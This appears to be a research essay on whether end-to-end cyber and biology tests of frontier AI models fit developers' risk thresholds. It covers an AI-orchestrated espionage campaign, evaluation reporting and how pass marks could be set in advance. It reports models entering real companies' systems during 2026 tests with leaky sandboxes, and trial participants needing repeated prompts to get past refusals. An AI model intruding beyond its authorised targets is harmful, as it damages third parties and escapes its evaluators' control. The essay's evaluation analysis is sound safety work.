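Several experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared technical details privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to step in. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first claimed thousands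 of requests per second and now claims thousands of requests, often several per second.

The attack's attribution to a Chinese state group was also in doubt. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reported that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution, which a Chinese embassy spokesperson called "unfounded speculation".

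The attribution matters little for judging what the model can do. Easterly's objection matters much more, because without those details nobody can separate Claude's contribution from the tools'. Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques casts doubt on how new the campaign was, but it also makes failed tests less reassuring. If common tools were enough to get into some large organisations, an attacker may not need a model that can solve the hardest challenges.

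Anthropic did not name the model version, so a strict comparison with test results is impossible. The group probably used a model earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.5, such as Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, because Anthropic detected the campaign about two weeks before its *AI for Cyber Defenders* (2025) presented Sonnet 4.5's cyber skills on 29 September. Even if the model was Opus 4, the campaign would not contradict Anthropic's judgement that Opus 4 had no catastrophically risky cyber capabilities, because people did part of the work and the known damage was far below Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

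### Intrusions during tests in 2026

In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test run by Irregular. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that the model was targeting a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The test environment should have been cut off from the internet but was not. Google said that the model stopped each time after detecting that it had entered a real service. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it took no information.

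These intrusions don't contradict Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero on 13 simulated attacks. Google did not identify the model behind the intrusions and said only that it wasn't Google's latest. Even the same model could produce both results, because getting into a company's system is an early stage of an attack, and the model stopped there, whereas each of the 13 challenges required a complete operation.

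The intrusions do show that real targets can be easier than test ones. According to press accounts, the model got in through simple security lapses in all three cases and needed none of the advanced exploitation that hard CTFs measure.

Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in July. It had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner left access available. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. Mythos 5 is hardly a reverse case, since it also did well on Irregular's multi-stage attacks.

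Meta also reported an incident. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Meta said its model had neither escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) nor carried out a sophisticated cyberattack. In TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, an Irregular spokesperson describes the Gemini incident as "the same issue that was already reported". Headlines about models breaking out therefore overstate what happened in at least some of these tests, since an open connection is not evidence that a model can defeat containment.

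METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, whereas OpenAI's long tests of GPT-6 Astra allowed up to 64 subagents. A fair comparison between the attack and a system card would need to match the number of agents as well as the model, because hundreds of agents sharing what they find may succeed where one gets stuck.

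### What attackers can supply and choose

An experiment described by Anthropic shows most directly how much human-built tools can change an end-to-end result. Researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks, including a copy of the one involved in the Equifax data breach. Without help, no model completed a multi-stage attack on any network. With Incalmo, a toolkit the researchers built, models completed attacks on nine of the ten. The researchers designed some of the tools with these networks in mind, so an attacker would need to add others for real targets. Even so, anyone who saw only the results without Incalmo would have badly underestimated what the models could do with a good toolkit.

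Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose a model and its operator can get into only 5% of organisations. They would usually fail a test on a single network, but they would have about a 79% chance of getting into at least one of 30 organisations, assuming the attempts were independent. GTG-1002's handful of successes among roughly 30 targets fits this pattern. A developer that tests a model on a few well-built networks learns little about how it would perform against the weakest organisation on an attacker's list.

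Attackers don't need the strongest model either. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the misuse of Claude that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in cybersecurity and six other areas. All but one of the cases involved only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos classes. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, but these cases suggest that attackers may use a model well before it leads the test rankings.

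Real operations also face obstacles that most cyber ranges leave out. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 and banned its accounts, and most of the group's targets apparently kept it out. Successful attacks get far more publicity than failed ones, so a collection of real incidents makes models look more capable than they are.

Evaluators could measure how much a model's failures depend on the lack of a human partner by rerunning the failed attacks with an operator. The operator might have ten minutes per stage to check the model's findings and choose the next step. If the model then succeeded, the developer would know roughly how much human time the model needs to complete the attack.

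## The objection that end-to-end tests do not fit the thresholds

When component and end-to-end tests disagree, the end-to-end test may be a poor guide to a particular threshold, even though it looks more like a real attack. Calibrating a test means fitting it to a threshold, so that models above the threshold usually pass and models below it usually fail. This table uses invented pass rates to show what happens when a test is too easy or too hard.

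| Test | Pass rate of models above the threshold | Pass rate of models below it | Odds of being above the threshold after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 98% | 70% | 1.4 times higher | 15 times lower |
| Well matched | 90% | 10% | 9 times higher | 9 times lower |
| Too hard | 20% | 1% | 20 times higher | 1.2 times lower |

Failing an easy test or passing a hard one is informative. A developer can use one of each, but if a model passes the easy test and fails the hard one, it is still unclear whether the model meets the threshold. This happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, which passed OpenAI's cyber range and failed Irregular's scenarios.

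Nobody can measure these rates directly, because nobody has a set of models known to be above a threshold for severe harm. Developers instead have to argue that a test fits the threshold by comparing the test with the real task, and a test can be easier than the task in one way and harder in another. A cyber range without defenders is easier to attack than a real network, but a model working on it alone lacks the help a human attacker could give.

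### Tests without defenders

OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity refers to "reasonably hardened targets", but OpenAI concedes that its cyber range lacks active defenders and real-world clutter. The operations it worries about are also much longer than a range scenario. It describes them as sustained campaigns, often with custom tools, and distinguishes them from opportunistic crime such as ordinary phishing and ransomware. A model that completes a scenario once in 16 trials has shown only a small part of what such a campaign requires.

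AISI gave similar caveats about Claude Mythos Preview's first complete run of the 32-step attack. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI still considered that question open in May, after a newer version of the model had completed both of the institute's ranges.

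If each of the 32 steps also carried a 2% chance that defenders would notice and end the attack, the newer version's completion rate would fall from 60% to about 31%. With a 5% chance per step, it would fall to about 12%. A model might avoid some detection by working more quietly, but AISI's range does not reward it for doing so.

Outside commentators treated the caveats differently. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* limits its claim in the headline and explains that the range had no defenders or security monitoring. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, credits AISI with having "debunked extreme fears" by showing that the model is not yet a push-button cyber-weapon. AISI's results don't support that reading, because a test without defenders can't show whether the model would beat them.

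The research organisation RAND also came to doubt undefended tests, after its own challenges became too easy. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted cybersecurity challenges that included three end-to-end attack chains. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

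Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, and the estimated uplift was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, so the models may have helped them more with getting started than with carrying out the attack. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests.

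Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had been given eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

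The retest changed both the models and the way they were used, since participants in the trial had used chatbots and Claude Code runs commands itself, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models. RAND's claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks is also an inference, because no novices took part in the retest. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning about systems that haven't been fully repaired after a breach. The warning is fair, but the earlier progress also made this model's task easier than starting from scratch.

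Sperisen and colleagues conclude that useful tests will probably need active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They add that testing attack alone leaves out whatever help AI gives defenders. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring, security software on individual machines and real-time incident response. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses another format, in which AI agents attack their opponents' systems while defending their own and keeping their services running. It describes such tests against live opponents as scarce.

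Adding defenders makes a test more expensive and creates a new calibration problem, because the score then depends on the defenders' skill. A model might beat an overworked administrator but lose to a specialist team, so the evaluator has to decide which defender fits a "reasonably hardened" target. The evaluator could at least make that choice visible by testing against several levels of defence and reporting each result.

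The best reply to the objection is that many real targets are poorly defended too. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. The accidental intrusions during tests in 2026 also relied on simple security lapses. Passing an undefended range is therefore evidence of a real danger, but not the one in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI could close the gap by adding defences to its range or by setting a separate threshold for low-effort attacks on many weak targets. Until it does, a pass is a reason for precaution but does not prove that a model meets the High threshold.

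### When a failure stops being reassuring

In 2024, Luca Righetti described the opposite problem in biology. A company wants to know whether its model could help a layperson make a biological weapon. The model does well on a biology quiz, but critics reply that anyone could have looked up the answers. Experts then write questions that a search engine can't answer, and the model does as well as doctoral students, but critics object that knowing facts is different from adapting a protocol to a particular laboratory. If a later model can correct faulty protocols, a novice might still lack the manual skill to follow its advice, or not know what to ask.

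At each stage, a failure suggests the model is probably safe, but a success only leads to a harder test. Righetti worried that models might match experts on every available test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly action. Others expected failures to stop providing reassurance at about the same time. Around the start of 2025, the researcher Buck Shlegeris, quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

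In biology, both were largely right about the tests, but developers added safeguards without waiting for conclusive evidence. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes these safeguards, which were less burdensome than some measures Righetti had in mind, such as pausing development.

Righetti proposed starting from a test that would convince nearly everyone and working backwards. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, perhaps three months, and access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab. They would have to find the protocols, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' customer checks themselves. Hong and colleagues' later laboratory trial was easier in one respect because the organisers supplied the materials.

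Success on Righetti's test would be very hard to dismiss, but failure would be much easier to dismiss than failure on a biology quiz. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns meaningful help to people with basic technical training. A model could provide that help and still be unable to guide a complete beginner through every stage, including buying the supplies. Once a test is so hard that a model at the threshold would often fail it, a failure is weak evidence about which side of the threshold a model is on.

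Righetti also left open whether a success rate of 5% of participants would be alarming or whether it should be 50%. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the group without AI did about as well on the core tasks as the group with it, so a success rate alone can't be the pass mark. For an uplift threshold, the pass mark has to be a difference between the two groups.

Cyber tests raise the same question about partial success. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* reports that only 1 of 18 models completed a full attack, but argues that "this is not the threshold for danger". Four other models gained full control of the network's domain, the system that manages its accounts and machines. Another four moved from one machine to others, and all but one of the 18 broke into the network. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger. Still, a pass/fail score would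 treat the model that never got in the same as the four that took over the domain. The 17 failures are weak evidence about a threshold for saving human attackers time, though they are relevant to one for full automation.

The best defence of hard end-to-end tests is that the thresholds are demanding too. They concern severe harm, and the attacks that have caused such harm were whole operations, so a test that requires a whole operation may be about as hard as the threshold. Anyone who claims that a test is too hard should be able to describe a model that crosses the threshold but fails the test. Such a model is easy to describe under OpenAI's definition of High, because a model can qualify by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without running a campaign. It is harder to describe under a definition that requires the model to automate an attack on a whole company.

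Evaluators can check whether a test fits a threshold by asking teams with roughly the ability the threshold describes to attempt the task under the same conditions as the model. If these teams usually fail, the test is too hard for a model's failure to be reassuring. In RAND's trial, which is a rough example, nearly all the technical participants failed the harder attack chains within eight hours, so a model could have failed those chains too and still been as capable as they were.

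Early tests don't need to fit the thresholds perfectly. According to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a developer can use easier tests or weaker elicitation as long as it is running the full test well by the time a model crosses the threshold. This works only if the developer knows roughly where the threshold lies on the easier test.

### Scores without pass marks

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims about which capabilities their models lacked. His main complaint was that the companies published scores without explaining how they got from the scores to their conclusions.

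OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests and was close to saturating the fourth. He thought these scores suggested that o3 already had the capability, and OpenAI did not explain why it had concluded otherwise. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional CTFs. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be sufficient.

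Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help with the key bottleneck stages in making a weapon. The only supporting scores it published came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human results for comparison. Stein-Perlman thought the cyber scores were low enough to suggest that the model was below the critical level, but Google had not published the threshold score. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies model evals*, he noted that solving 4 of 12 hard challenges had apparently triggered Google's alert. He thought better tools might have raised the score considerably.

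Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biology capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds absurd, including the one for Anthropic's questions on biological weapons. For its three cyber ranges, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 had done well on tests that Anthropic called key indicators of catastrophic risk.

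He also thought that poor elicitation had made the models look weaker than they were. Anthropic measured 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, although METR had already obtained 0.51 from an older Claude model on the same tasks. Google's score on its AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google recalculated it to allow several attempts. In his earlier post, he described how other researchers had raised the score on one of Meta's hacking tests from 5% to 100% by letting models reason in writing and use tools. A pass mark therefore means little unless the developer states how many attempts and which tools the model gets.

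One reader defended high pass marks by arguing that current tests require little long-term memory, so a strong score is poor evidence of usefulness in real work. Component scores can mislead for the same reason. But the reader admitted that this argument doesn't explain why Anthropic treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently.

Later reports have met some of these complaints.

| Developer | Missing in spring 2025 | Published since | Still missing |
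|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | How its cyber scores relate to High | Three required skills, a benchmark for each, and a rule for models that pass all three | The passing scores in the text of its cards |
| Google DeepMind | A cyber threshold score and details of elicitation | Attempts, tools and transcript checks for Gemini 3 Pro | A pass mark for the 13 full attacks |
| Anthropic | Scores from its cyber ranges | AISI's range results for Claude Opus 5 | A formal cyber threshold to compare them with |

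OpenAI has been more open about pass marks in biology, such as the one for TroubleshootingBench. But it was already treating its recent models as High in biology, so scoring above or below that mark would probably not have changed the safeguards.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommends that Anthropic explain in its model cards how each test relates to a specific risk, and with what limitations. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. Running more tests with more partners can reveal more about a model, but it doesn't show what score would change the company's decision.

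Developers can reply that no single score should decide such a question, and that a cutoff chosen in advance may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic, for example, did not treat Opus 4's score above a "rule-in" cutoff in virology as decisive. This is a good reason to allow exceptions, and also to publish the cutoff so that readers can see when a developer has made an exception and judge its explanation.

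### Fixing the pass mark in advance

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that covers most of what Stein-Perlman found missing. It has 28 criteria, which they revised after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks but expect that it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. To let an outsider judge whether a test fits a threshold, a report would have to state:

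- who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and which of the model's abilities would help them
- which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before running the test
- which version of the model it tested, with what safeguards, prompts, tools and computing budget
- how well people did on the same test, and how qualified they were
- what evidence would show that the conclusion was wrong

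Some of these details could help an attacker, so the standard lets a developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement instead. Readers then do not have to rely on the developer's word alone. But the standard only grades reporting, so a report could meet every criterion and still rest on a badly chosen test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For more than two thirds of the criteria, at least one of the three reports fully or partly met them. A report's account of any single test generally met far fewer, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other's reporting. None of the reports stated concretely what would falsify its conclusions. All three reviewers had helped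 write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

Their comparison also shows that a small change in a test can make its pass mark wrong. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on virology questions that asked for a single correct answer. On SecureBio's harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version did not show. A pass mark chosen for one version would be wrong for the other.

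McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a pass mark for a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has the skill and would lead to further tests.

A developer could make the same kind of statement before an end-to-end cyber test. All the figures in this example are invented.

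| Item | Statement before the test |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened company networks |
| Test | 20 different simulated networks with monitoring and defenders who respond, one attempt at each |
| Elicitation | A version that rarely refuses, with standard attack tools and a fixed token budget |
| Evidence of fit | Professional teams with about the ability in the threshold complete 30% of the networks |
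| Pass mark | 3 of the 20 networks |
| Result of 0 to 2 | Below the threshold, for this model and budget |
| Result of 3 or more | Apply the safeguards and investigate further |

If the results on different networks are independent, a model that completes 30% of such networks on average would miss the pass mark about 4% of the time. A weaker model that completes 5% would reach it about 8% of the time. Lowering the mark to two networks would cut the stronger model's chance of missing it to less than 1% but raise the weaker model's chance of reaching it to about 26%. A developer that worries more about missing a dangerous model than about restricting a harmless one might prefer the lower mark, but it should choose the mark before it sees the score.

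The 30% is the most debatable entry because it depends on which teams the developer hires and how well they represent the threshold. Publishing the figure lets outsiders dispute it and work out how much it matters. For example, if a model at the threshold would complete only 15% of the networks, it would complete fewer than three about 40% of the time, and a failure would no longer be good evidence that the model was below the threshold.
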